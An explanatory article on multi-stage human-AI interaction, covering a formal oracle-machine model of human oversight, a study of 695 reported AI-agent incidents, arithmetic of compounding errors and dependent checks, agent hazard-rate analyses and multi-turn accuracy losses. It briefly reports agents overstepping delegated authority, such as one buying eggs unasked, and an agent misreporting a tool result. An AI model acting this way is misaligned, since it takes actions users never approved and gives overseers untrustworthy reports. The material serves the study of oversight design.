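# Multi-stage human-AI interaction and how its failures grow with complexity

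## What multi-stage interaction is and how it differs from a single human check

In multi-stage human-AI interaction, a person and an AI system take turns, and each turn shapes what the other does next. For example, a person might draft a letter with a chatbot, read the draft, ask for changes and then react to the new version. In a single human check, which is more familiar, the system completes its work and a person makes one decision about the result. People often call both "human in the loop", although the person has very different powers in each.

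*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a route planner for car drivers that illustrate the difference. In the simplest, the driver enters a start and a destination, the planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. In the second, the planner shows several routes with labels such as fastest, most fuel-efficient or most reliable, and the driver picks one. In the third, the driver starts with a looser request, to visit a sibling. The planner does some computing and asks when the driver is travelling, computes further and asks when the driver has to arrive, then asks what the driver needs to bring and whether anyone else is coming. An early answer can decide which questions come later and how many there are, so the planner could not ask them all at the start. Instead of a driving route, the result may be a train connection,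 a different day closer to the sibling's birthday, or advice against travelling because of the weather.

The accept-or-reject planner is a case of trivial monitoring, in which the person can only let the machine finish or stop it. Choosing from several routes is an endpoint action, in which the machine works and then one human decision completes the result. The planner with the chain of questions is an involved interaction, which has more than one real query to the person and may have no limit on the number set in advance. A real query is a question whose answer changes which final results remain possible. "Decision point" is a broader term for any moment when a person's answer, approval or correction enters the process, so the accept-or-reject planner has a decision point but no real query.

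Involved interaction is already common, since any long exchange with a chatbot can qualify, but design advice has been slower to cover it. In 2024, Andersen and Maalej catalogued ten design patterns for human-in-the-loop systems. Three of these are for systems in use, and Chiodo and colleagues classify all three as trivial monitoring or endpoint action.

### The formal version

The definitions come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. They use the oracle machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1939. It is an ordinary program that can pause, write a question on a special tape and find the answer there at the next step, with no account of where the answer came from. (In 1936 he had described a similar device, the "choice machine", which cannot continue at certain points until an outside operator makes a choice.)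 Chiodo and colleagues replace the oracle with a person. The developer writes the program, and the person supplies a function f that turns each question into an answer.

Let x be the starting input and g(x) the final result. The three setups then differ in how f enters the formula for g.

In trivial monitoring, g(x) = t(x), where t is a total function, meaning that it yields an output for every input. The program alone determines t, regardless of the person's answers. The person can write an emergency-stop symbol that halts the program with no output, but a halt does not count as one of the possible results.

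In an endpoint action, g(x) = f(r(x)). The program turns the input into a single question r(x), here the list of labelled routes, and the person's answer is the result. This is a many-one reduction: the program translates each instance of one problem into one instance of another and takes over the answer unaltered. ("Many-one" because several different inputs may lead to the same question.)

In an involved interaction the formula becomes a chain:

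- q₁ = r₁(x), and the person answers a₁ = f(q₁)
- q₂ = r₂(x, a₁), and the person answers a₂ = f(q₂)
- and so on up to some number k of questions, after which g(x) = h(x, a₁, …, aₖ)

Each question can depend on every earlier answer, and so can the number of questions, k. The program can also keep computing after the last answer. This is a Turing reduction, the most general way for a program to use an oracle. Every many-one reduction is a Turing reduction that asks a single question and does nothing after the answer. Some Turing reductions are not many-one reductions, even if they ask only one question. For example, suppose an oracle can determine whether a given program runs forever. One can find out whether the program ever stops by asking the oracle and flipping its answer, but no translation of the question makes the flip unnecessary. Chiodo and colleagues leave open whether such a fine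 distinction matters when the oracle is a human being.

Many kinds of interaction fall between one closing question and an unbounded chain, but the formal analysis covers only those two extremes, by design. One intermediate case matters because many real products resemble it. Suppose the route planner asks twenty yes-or-no questions that stay the same whatever the driver answers. Because no question depends on an earlier answer, the program could combine all twenty into one question at the end, and the driver would choose once from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. No driver could use such a list, while twenty short questions are tolerable. Two setups can therefore be nearly equivalent mathematically but very different for the person who has to answer. The formal definitions sort processes by what a person's answers can change. They don't account for how tired or careless the person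 becomes while answering, which plays a central part in most failures of multi-stage work.

The person called an "oracle" in this model need not always be right. Chiodo and colleagues allow the person to be wrong, to answer the same question differently at different times, or to be several people in succession. As an example of inconsistency, they cite radiologists whose readings of prostate scans grow more pessimistic later in the day. The function f counts as fixed only from the developer's point of view, because the developer cannot predict or control the answers and has to build a program that can handle any of them. If the developer could predict the answers, there would be little computational reason to ask a person, although law or morality may still require it.

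*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also treats human judgement as an oracle, whose answers vary at random even when the same question is repeated. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, formalises oversight more narrowly, as a function that takes the input data, the machine's prediction and the overseer's own expertise and returns either accept or reject. With the same two buttons on the screen, this is trivial monitoring in the sense above if a rejection ends the process, and an endpoint action if the overseer then decides the case personally.

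### What involved interaction offers and how it fails

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, and their first argument is mathematical. Computability theorists usually fix a problem and look for oracles that would solve it, so they consider a many-one reduction the stronger result because it needs only one question. A designer of human-AI systems instead starts with a particular person, whose knowledge and judgement are fixed, and wants to solve as many problems as possible with that person's help. Since every endpoint action is a special case of a Turing reduction, the more general form can solve every problem the endpoint form can, and some others.

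They add four practical benefits:

- The person has more influence on the outcome.
- There is more room for the person's values to enter, at the stages where the machine most needs them.
- The person can spot a problem before it reaches the final output.
- Intermediate steps become visible, because the machine has to put each question in terms a person can understand.

The last benefit is easiest to see in credit scoring. A bank employee who receives only a final score learns nothing about how it arose. If the system asks midway whether the applicant's postcode is relevant, the employee finds out that the postcode is in play and can object. The process is still opaque between questions, but there are now several small black boxes with readable joints between them, where before there was one large one. (The same chain makes it harder to attribute the outcome to any one decision, a cost that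 bears on responsibility.)

These arguments show what a multi-stage setup makes possible, but not that a typical one is safer. The mathematical result concerns which problems a program could solve with a given source of answers, if someone wrote the right program. It doesn't account for the chance that an answer is wrong. A process that draws on twenty answers can benefit from good judgement in each, but a mistake in any of them can also affect the result. The practical benefits are conditional too, since people can detect problems earlier only if they are still looking for them.

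Chiodo and colleagues call involved interaction the most complex of the setups and expect its failures to be harder to identify as a result. In trivial monitoring, the likely problem is a passive person who tires, lacks the courage to press stop, or shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In an endpoint action, the risk is concentrated in a single judgement. If the display is confusing or the time too short, that judgement suffers, and no later step can catch the mistake.

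A multi-stage interaction spreads the risk over the whole exchange. Unclear roles do more damage when work changes hands repeatedly. The machine may adapt to its user in ways nobody intended. People tire over a long session, and small biases can build up from one decision to the next. A subtler danger is that many exchanges can be mistaken for real engagement when the person's small contributions have barely changed the output.

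They sort these failures into five categories, from the purely technical to the purely social. Failures of the machine include biased or false outputs and unexpected inputs. Failures of process and workflow include too little time to react, late notification, and a person without the power to intervene. Typical problems at the interface between person and machine are outputs the reader cannot understand, poor design and insufficient training. Human failures include fatigue, stress, automation bias and lack of courage. Outside circumstances include unreasonable laws, political pressure and a poor safety culture. The categories apply to all three setups, and a single accident can involve several of them.

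The evidence behind the list is modest. One author sat on the ethics advisory board of a programme for young AI companies, advised more than 25 start-ups between 2020 and 2022, and ran in-depth workshops with three further firms. Technical staff there understood how software fails but were much less sure about non-technical failures. Several times they told the adviser that a problem would be "human error" and so not the company's responsibility. Because of this attitude, the scheme divides non-technical failures into four categories. The group then compared the list with published research on automation and human oversight.

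A peer-reviewed version, *Formalising human-in-the-loop* (2026), appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. Nobody in this work counted failures, so the claim that one setup is more prone to fatigue and another to interface trouble is a reasoned expectation. The consultations also ended in the year ChatGPT came out, before many of today's long exchanges between people and AI systems existed.

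### Evidence from reported incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University analysed a much larger set of 695 documented incidents. They studied agents, which are AI systems that take actions over several steps, such as editing files or buying goods, towards a goal a user has set. They used the term broadly, including chatbots and voice assistants as a baseline for comparison with systems that do more on their own.

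The incidents come from two public collections of AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched for known agent products, for an "agentic" tag and for titles with the words "agent" or "bot". That gave 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They read the source reports and discarded 255 records, 135 because the system was not an agent, 52 because no actual failure or harm had occurred, and 68 because the harm had not arisen between the agent and the people who used or encountered it.

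When the team checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over, 23 qualified. If that rate holds across all 2,775, the study missed roughly 230 eligible incidents, or about a quarter of the total. All 23 fitted the existing scheme, so the gap affects the counts more than the categories.

Two of the researchers built the scheme by describing what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouping similar breakdowns, and revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds until the definitions were stable. This produced 12 failure modes, or distinct ways in which the joint process goes wrong. They arranged the modes in three stages taken from an older set of design guidelines: during the interaction, once something has gone wrong, and over time. One incident can show several modes, so the 695 incidents have 1,142 labels in total.

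The coders also rated each incident as low or high autonomy. Autonomy is low if the user takes part each time the system contributes. It is high if the agent leads and the user delegates the task, approves proposals or watches. The coders based the rating on the role people actually had when the failure occurred, rather than the role described by the product's maker.

To test the coding, both researchers independently labelled the same 139 incidents. Their agreement was good. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two coders always agree, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes. Agreement was lowest for gradual behavioural drift, probably because a slow change is harder to recognise in a news report than a deleted file.

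The table gives the number of incidents that Wang and colleagues assigned to each mode.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
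| | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

Every failure mode occurs in both bands, although two of the combinations have only five and six cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy changes the form a failure takes more often than its basic kind. A wrong answer that a user could have disputed becomes an action already carried out. For example, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. They think much depends on the configuration, meaning how much the system completes between human contributions and whether any of those contributions comes before the step that matters. The same model can fail differently on the same task under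 two configurations. Similarly, in the route planner example, three arrangements around one task give the driver three different kinds of power.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this finding. They derived the modes from a collection of 453 low-autonomy incidents and only 242 high-autonomy ones. The modes may therefore fit the high-autonomy incidents less well than they seem to, and a collection made up mostly of autonomous agents could have led to different modes. The incidents also run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall largely in the later years, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing older products with newer ones.

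The counts also cover only reported incidents, so they do not show how common each kind of failure is. Severe harms, consumer products and stories in the English-language press are probably overrepresented, while mistakes that companies catch internally rarely enter the record. Most importantly, nobody knows how many exchanges of each kind went well, so the counts of 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones do not show that close human involvement is riskier.

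The two bands also do not match the three setups. The low band includes both a long conversation in which the user responds to every message and a single false news alert pushed to the phone of someone who had no decision to make. The high band includes both cases where users approved a plan beforehand and cases where they saw only a summary afterwards. A finer division would have needed facts that the repositories do not record, such as whether a checkpoint existed and how many actions separated the last human input from the harm. The 695 incidents are therefore good evidence that particular failures happen and of how they unfold, but they cannot show whether another decision point would have prevented them.

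## How errors add up over many stages

Simple probability can show when one more decision point would help. Suppose an AI system prepares a company's budget in 20 steps, such as reading invoices, converting currencies and adding up categories, and the budget is right only if every step is right. Let e be the chance that each step goes wrong. Assume for now that the steps are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance of completing n steps without an error is then (1 − e)ⁿ.

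An error rate of 2% sounds low. Over 20 steps, though, the chance that everything is right falls to 0.98²⁰, or 66.8%, and one budget in three contains a mistake. (The 2% and the other rates in this example are illustrations. Real ones vary with the task and the person.)

### A human check at every step

Now suppose a person looks over each step before the next one begins. The catch rate, c, is the share of existing errors that the person finds and repairs. People also make false corrections, which turn a correct step into a wrong one. Let f be the chance that this happens to a correct step. A step can then end up wrong in two ways:

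- The machine makes an error and the person misses it, with probability e(1 − c).
- The machine gets the step right and the person spoils it, with probability (1 − e)f.

Suppose each step has an error rate e, and a check fixes a fraction c of the errors but makes a fraction f of the correct steps wrong. The remaining error rate per step is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. With e = 2%, c = 70% and f = 0.5%, this is 0.6% + 0.49% = 1.09%. Checking every step raises the chance that all 20 steps are right from 66.8% to 80.3%.

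The person now causes nearly half of the remaining errors. Without false corrections, success would reach 88.7%. A false-correction rate of half a percent matters this much because 98 of every 100 steps start out correct, so the person has 49 chances to spoil a correct step for every chance to fix a wrong one.

The check helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, so ec must exceed (1 − e)f. In the example, a catch rate below 24.5% would leave the company with worse budgets than if it had no check.

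As the machine improves, a person must catch a larger share of its errors for the check to help. At a machine error rate of 1%, that share is 49.5%. Once the error rate drops below about 0.5%, even a person who catches every error does more harm than good. Upgrading the model can therefore make a helpful check harmful, even if the person works exactly as before.

### One check at the end

The company could use an endpoint action instead. The machine completes all 20 steps, and the person reviews the finished budget once. Let c now stand for the share of faulty budgets that the person repairs completely, and f for the chance of spoiling a correct budget. The chance of a correct result is

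(1 − e)ⁿ(1 − f) + [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ]c

With f still at 0.5%, this single check needs a catch rate of only about 42% to match the 80.3% that 20 separate checks achieve. With a catch rate of 70%, it would reach 89.7%. The table gives the same comparison for other lengths.

| Steps | Success with no check | Success with a check at every step | Catch rate at which one final check does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
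| 5 | 90.4% | 94.7% | 49% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 89.6% | 45% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 80.3% | 42% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 57.8% | 34% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 33.4% | 23% |

The final check does better partly because of how the rates are defined. The final reviewer has one chance to spoil the result, while a person who checks every step has 20. But repairing a faulty budget requires finding every error in it. With 20 steps, 82% of faulty budgets contain just one error, but with 100 steps only 31% do, so the 23% in the last row is harder to achieve than it looks.

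Suppose the reviewer instead goes through the finished budget step by step, catching 70% of errors and spoiling 0.5% of correct steps. The arithmetic is the same as for 20 separate checks, so the result is again 80.3%. The timing of the check alone makes no difference, as long as the errors are still visible and reversible at the end.

A reviewer who checks only the final result often can't see or repair earlier errors. A wrong exchange rate may be easy to spot at the third step but invisible in the final total, and a payment may already have left the account. Suppose the reviewer can still see and repair the errors in only 60% of faulty budgets. The reviewer then has to repair about 70% of those budgets to match the step-by-step checks. If fewer than 42% of faulty budgets are still repairable, even a perfect reviewer can't match those checks. Late repair can also take more work, because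 an early mistake may force the machine to redo everything that followed.

### Checks that miss the same errors

Two checks that each miss 30% of errors will together let through 9% (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) only if the second reader's misses are independent of the first's. An error that the first reader overlooks because it looks plausible will probably look plausible to the second reader too, who may also read less carefully because someone has already checked.

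Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have dealt with dependence between human tasks for decades. Swain and Guttmann (1980) sorted this dependence into five levels in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Their method later became standard under the name THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). When the tasks are two checks, each level has a formula that converts k, the second check's miss rate on its own, into its miss rate after the first check has failed.

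| Dependence | Second check's miss rate after a first miss | With k = 30% | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 30% | 9% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 33.5% | 10% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 40% | 12% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 65% | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% |

Under high dependence, the two checks together miss more than twice as many errors as simple multiplication gives. Swain and Guttmann call full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual" and consider complete dependence unlikely too. They advise analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or space, and when the people have similar status, training and responsibilities. Analysts should be suspicious of a calculation that gives an extremely low chance of both people failing.

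In one of their examples, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If each miscalibration were an independent 1% error, all three would be wrong once in a million times. But they estimate a 1% chance that the technician sets up the test equipment wrongly, which would certainly make the first instrument wrong. When the second also seems to need adjusting, they expect nine technicians in ten to become suspicious and recheck the equipment. The tenth adjusts the second instrument and then the third. All three are therefore wrong once in a thousand times (0.01 × 0.1), a thousand times as often as if the errors were independent.

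Dependence can even make a second check harmful. In the budget example, one check at each step leaves an error rate of 1.09%. By the rule above, a second person with the same false-correction rate has to catch more than about 45% of what is left. If the second person works independently and catches 70%, success rises from 80.3% to 84.8%. Under high dependence the second person catches only 35%, and success falls to 78.5%, which is worse than with one checker. (This assumes that the second person overlooks the first person's false corrections as often as the machine's errors.)

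Dependence between the steps themselves has the opposite effect. Swain and Guttmann give an example of three tasks with error rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. Going from low to high dependence reduces the chance that at least one task fails from about 6% to 5.5%, but raises the chance that all three fail from roughly 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If a messy set of invoices causes several errors in one budget and leaves the other budgets clean, more than 66.8% of budgets will be free of errors. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the chance of an error somewhere in a chain of steps, and underestimates the chance that every check in a series misses an error.

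The numbers behind the five levels are weakly supported. The formulas place low, moderate and high dependence at about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from independence to certain failure. Swain and Guttmann chose these values because they gave believable answers for work in nuclear plants, and called them interim. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

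Yang and Park then estimated the degree of dependence from errors students made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, it ranged from about 20% to 100% of the way to certain failure. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, in which both actions failed only once or twice. The data also concern successive actions by one operator, not one person checking another. The 19.5% is therefore a reasonable warning about what a second check may miss, but not a measured rate for people who check AI systems.

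### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

In a long process, one error can also make the next more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. If a self-driving car is trained on recordings of a careful driver, most of its examples come from the middle of the lane. A small steering error takes it towards the edge, where it has few examples to copy, so it is more likely to steer wrongly again.

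Their result is an upper bound on the damage. Suppose the machine departs from the expert's behaviour with probability ε at each step as long as it is in familiar situations, and the task has T steps. A first mistake at step t spoils that step and, at worst, all the steps after it. Adding up the possible damage over all starting points gives at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

which never exceeds εT². The expected number of wrong steps can therefore grow with the square of the length of the task. A machine that returned to familiar situations immediately after each mistake would make only εT wrong steps on average.

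With a 2% error rate per step, a 20-step process has 0.4 wrong steps on average if it recovers immediately from each error, and 3.7 if it never recovers. With 40 steps, the averages are 0.8 and 12.8. Doubling the length therefore doubles the number of wrong steps when recovery is immediate, but multiplies it by about three and a half when there is no recovery.

The chance of finishing 20 steps with no mistakes is the same in both cases, 66.8%. Recovery affects how much goes wrong after the first mistake. The success formulas don't measure this, because they class a budget with one wrong step as just as faulty as a budget with fifteen. Intermediate decision points therefore have an advantage that the comparison with a final check leaves out. If a person corrected the process after every fifth step, the expected number of wrong steps would fall from 3.7 to 1.2, assuming the person noticed and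 repaired every problem.

The bound describes the worst case, and real systems often recover by themselves. Errors can still add up in conversations with language models, because a model's earlier errors stay in the text it works from and can cause more errors later.

### Whether the error rate stays the same

The most useful data for judging how well AI systems recover from errors come from METR, a research organisation that gives AI agents tasks of different lengths and records how often they succeed. It measures a task's length by how long a human needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

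Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model explained METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. The agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already come. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life and equals the 50% horizon. This is (1 − e)ⁿ with minutes in place of steps. The budget process with its 2% error rate has a half-life of about 34 steps.

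Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so 50% becomes 25%. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks could reach 99% reliability only on tasks of less than a minute.

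Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He claimed only that the model was roughly right, and the data already deviated from it. A constant hazard predicts that the 50% horizon will be about three times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the study, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's report, gives ratios between four and six across models.

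In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times:

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ]

Here s sets the time scale, and κ determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, rises if κ is larger and falls if κ is smaller. The estimates of κ for AI agents were mostly around 0.6, significantly below 1 for every model, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. With κ below 1, an agent that had completed the early part of a task without failing would be less likely to fail in the next part. Ord also warned that the Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. We can therefore learn little from the data about how agents perform at the reliability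 many jobs require.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such curves cannot establish that the hazard falls within a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time at each step of an easy task and 10% of the time at each step of a hard one, and half the tasks are hard. At the first step, the average failure rate is 5.5%. After 20 steps, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, and the average rate across all the remaining tasks is about 2.2%. The average has fallen by more than half, although the hazard within each task stayed constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved that even a rising hazard within each task can produce the same overall curve.

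Repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, the chance that an agent succeeds in both of two one-hour runs should equal its chance of succeeding in one two-hour run of equal difficulty. If both short runs succeed more often than the long run does, the hazard must be higher in the second hour of a long task than in the first.

Zhao applied this idea to two releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. In the older release, the intervals for all five frontier models lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard. These figures come from pairs of runs started at different times, because runs started together may fail for a shared technical reason. In the newer release, the intervals lay entirely on the rising side for three of the five frontier models for which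 the comparison was possible. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks that humans had been timed on, this was true of none of the ten frontier models.

The test relies on the strong assumptions that the mix of difficulties does not change with task length and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task. METR's data cannot confirm the second assumption because they include no task at two lengths. The results would also fit if difficulty for the agent grew faster than human working time. Zhao suggests testing this by running agents on nested portions of the same task.

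A constant error rate is still a sensible starting point when designing a multi-stage process. The evidence does not support relaxing the checks just because the first half has gone well. METR's tasks also involve no interaction with other agents and can be scored automatically, so they resemble the work a machine does between decision points more than a conversation with a person.

### An experiment with a more constrained design

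If errors add up over steps, a system that makes fewer free decisions should do better. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared three ways of using a language model for static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it. The task was to turn a plain-English request into a result from Joern, a code-analysis tool with its own query language.

In the first design, the model wrote the query itself. In the second, it filled in a form with a few fixed fields, and ordinary software turned the form into a query. The third was an agent that chose among five tools, read the results and decided what to do next, for up to ten steps. Each design ran three times on each of 20 tasks.

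With Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model tested, the agent returned the correct result in 25.0% of trials, compared with 43.3% for direct queries and 58.3% for the form-based design. The agent used about eight times as much text as the form-based design on average. The form-based design solved every task the agent solved at least once. In 8 of 60 trials, the agent used up its ten steps without giving an answer. The three approaches ranked in the same order with two smaller models, and the agent was correct in 15.0% of trials with each.

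Narasimhan considers compounding errors a plausible explanation but says the experiment did not isolate them as the cause. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and Narasimhan calculates that 90% accuracy per step would give about 59% success overall, far above the observed 25%. Compounding alone would produce 25% only if accuracy were about 75% per step, and nobody measured accuracy per step.

Other differences between the designs could explain much of the gap. The software behind the form covered every task in the test, so people had already solved part of the problem by hand. The agent gave its answer as text, which is harder to compare with the correct output, and a more lenient comparison raised its score to 35.0%. Sometimes the agent got the right result from a tool and then misreported it. The 60 trials are also weaker evidence than 60 different tasks would be, because they repeat only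 20 tasks with the models' randomness minimized.

The experiment shows that extra steps can reduce accuracy even when each one gives the system new information. It didn't test human checks, because no person took part between the steps. To test whether compounding explains the lost accuracy, an experiment would have to vary only the number of steps and keep the design, tools and tasks the same.

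## How earlier turns mislead the model

A language model's earlier replies stay in the text it works from, so a wrong guess in the second turn of a chat can still affect the answer in the eighth. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this can lower performance by giving models the same tasks in a single message and spread over several turns.

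### The lost-in-conversation experiment

One task was to work out how long a boy called Jay needs to build up a supply of 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the multi-turn version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Separate messages then add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

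The researchers split 600 instructions in this way. The instructions covered six tasks: writing a Python function, writing a database query, issuing commands to other software, solving a school maths problem, writing a caption for a table, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. In each turn, it revealed at most one piece of the instruction, which it chose and reworded to fit the conversation. The researchers did not warn the model under test that more facts were coming.

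A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or when the user had nothing left to reveal. Models could therefore answer several times in the multi-turn version, but only once when they received the full instruction at once. Even so, all 15 models, from eight developers, scored lower on every kind of task when they received the facts one at a time. The experiment ran each model ten times on each instruction in each main setup, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

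The team compared five ways of delivering the same facts to two of the models on four of the tasks. The table gives the average percentage of correct results.

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces joined in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then a final recap of all the pieces | 76.6 | 66.5 |
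| One new piece per turn, with a recap of the earlier ones each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The joined pieces control for any information lost in splitting and rewording the instructions. Across all 15 models and six tasks, the score with the joined pieces was 95.1% of the score with the original instruction, so most of the drop in performance must come from spreading the facts over a conversation.

The size of the loss depends on whether it is measured in points or as a share of the original score. GPT-4.1's score on Python tasks fell from 96.6% to 72.6%, a drop of 24 percentage points, or 25% of the original score. On summaries its score fell from 26.5 to 13.3, a drop of only 13 points but half of the original score. The headline figure of 39% is an average of such relative losses. Laban and colleagues also report a drop of 25 percentage points, from 90% to 65%. The 90% can't be an average over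 all six tasks, because even the best model averaged only 78% on them with the full instruction.

To see whether the number of pieces mattered, the team divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces while keeping the tasks the same. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two pieces were enough to cause the loss, and finer division made little difference. Starting work before all the facts are known seems to cause much of the loss. If each extra step simply added its own small risk of error, finer division would have made the loss larger.

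A translation task supports this reading. Each turn added two German sentences to a document, and the model had to translate everything so far. Both models tested did at least as well as when they received the whole document at once, probably because new sentences didn't require changes to the old translation. But in the snowball problem, the fact about melting changes the entire answer.

The experiment's main weakness is its simulated user, which was designed to supply facts, not to check answers. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse, because real users may leave out facts or misunderstand the model. But a real user might also notice a wrong answer and object, so the experiment is best read as measuring how models behave when nobody corrects them.

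### A wider gap between good and bad runs

A lower average can mean that a model has become less capable or less consistent. Suppose a model averages 90% with full instructions and 60% over several turns. It might solve six tasks out of ten every time and always fail the other four, which would be a loss of aptitude. Or it might still be able to solve nine of the ten but succeed on each in only six or seven runs out of ten, in which case its reliability has fallen but its aptitude hasn't changed.

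Laban and colleagues defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, roughly the score of its best runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the facts arrived over several turns, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. On the same instruction, the best and worst runs were about 50 points apart.

This measure of aptitude is generous, because on a task with only right and wrong answers, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten gets full marks. The finding means that models can usually still find the right answer in conversation, not that they are nearly as good as they are with a full instruction. A user who has only one conversation can't count on getting the right answer.

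Making the models less random did not make them reliable over several turns. Language models choose their words partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. With the full instruction, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. Over several turns, it stayed at about 30 points, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0. Models can still vary slightly at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can lead to a different next message, after which the conversations move further apart.

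### How large the effect is now

Newer models still have the problem, though some to a lesser degree. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same six kinds of task with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 percentage points when the facts arrived over several turns, and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. The older GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and the small open model Qwen3-14B lost 22.4.

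The best estimate for 2026 is therefore a loss of about 14 to 16 percentage points, 15% to 29% less than GPT-4o lost in the same test. The new figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025. GPT-4o's loss in the original experiment works out at 28 points, nine more than in the retest, although the model has the same name and the tasks are similar in kind. The retest used temperature 0 and scored only the final answer, so part of any apparent improvement since 2025 may come from the method. It also included no Claude or Gemini model.

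Other tests show that losing accuracy over several turns is common but not inevitable, and that the size of the loss depends on the system and the task. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users changed their requests as well as added to them, and some models lost up to roughly 30% of their single-turn accuracy. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), systems that look up documents before answering also became less accurate over several turns, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

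### Answers that come too early

The snowball problem shows how an early answer can mislead the model. Suppose the model is told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and it answers "three hours". Then the user mentions the melting. The model should recalculate from the start, but it may try to adjust its old answer. It may reason that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 72 minutes to replace them, for a total of 4 hours and 12 minutes. This looks careful but ignores the snowballs that melt during those 72 minutes.

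In the 2025 experiment, models did much worse when they answered early. On the Python and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models did better when they answered late. Waiting may not have caused the improvement, since the problems that led to early answers may also have been harder.

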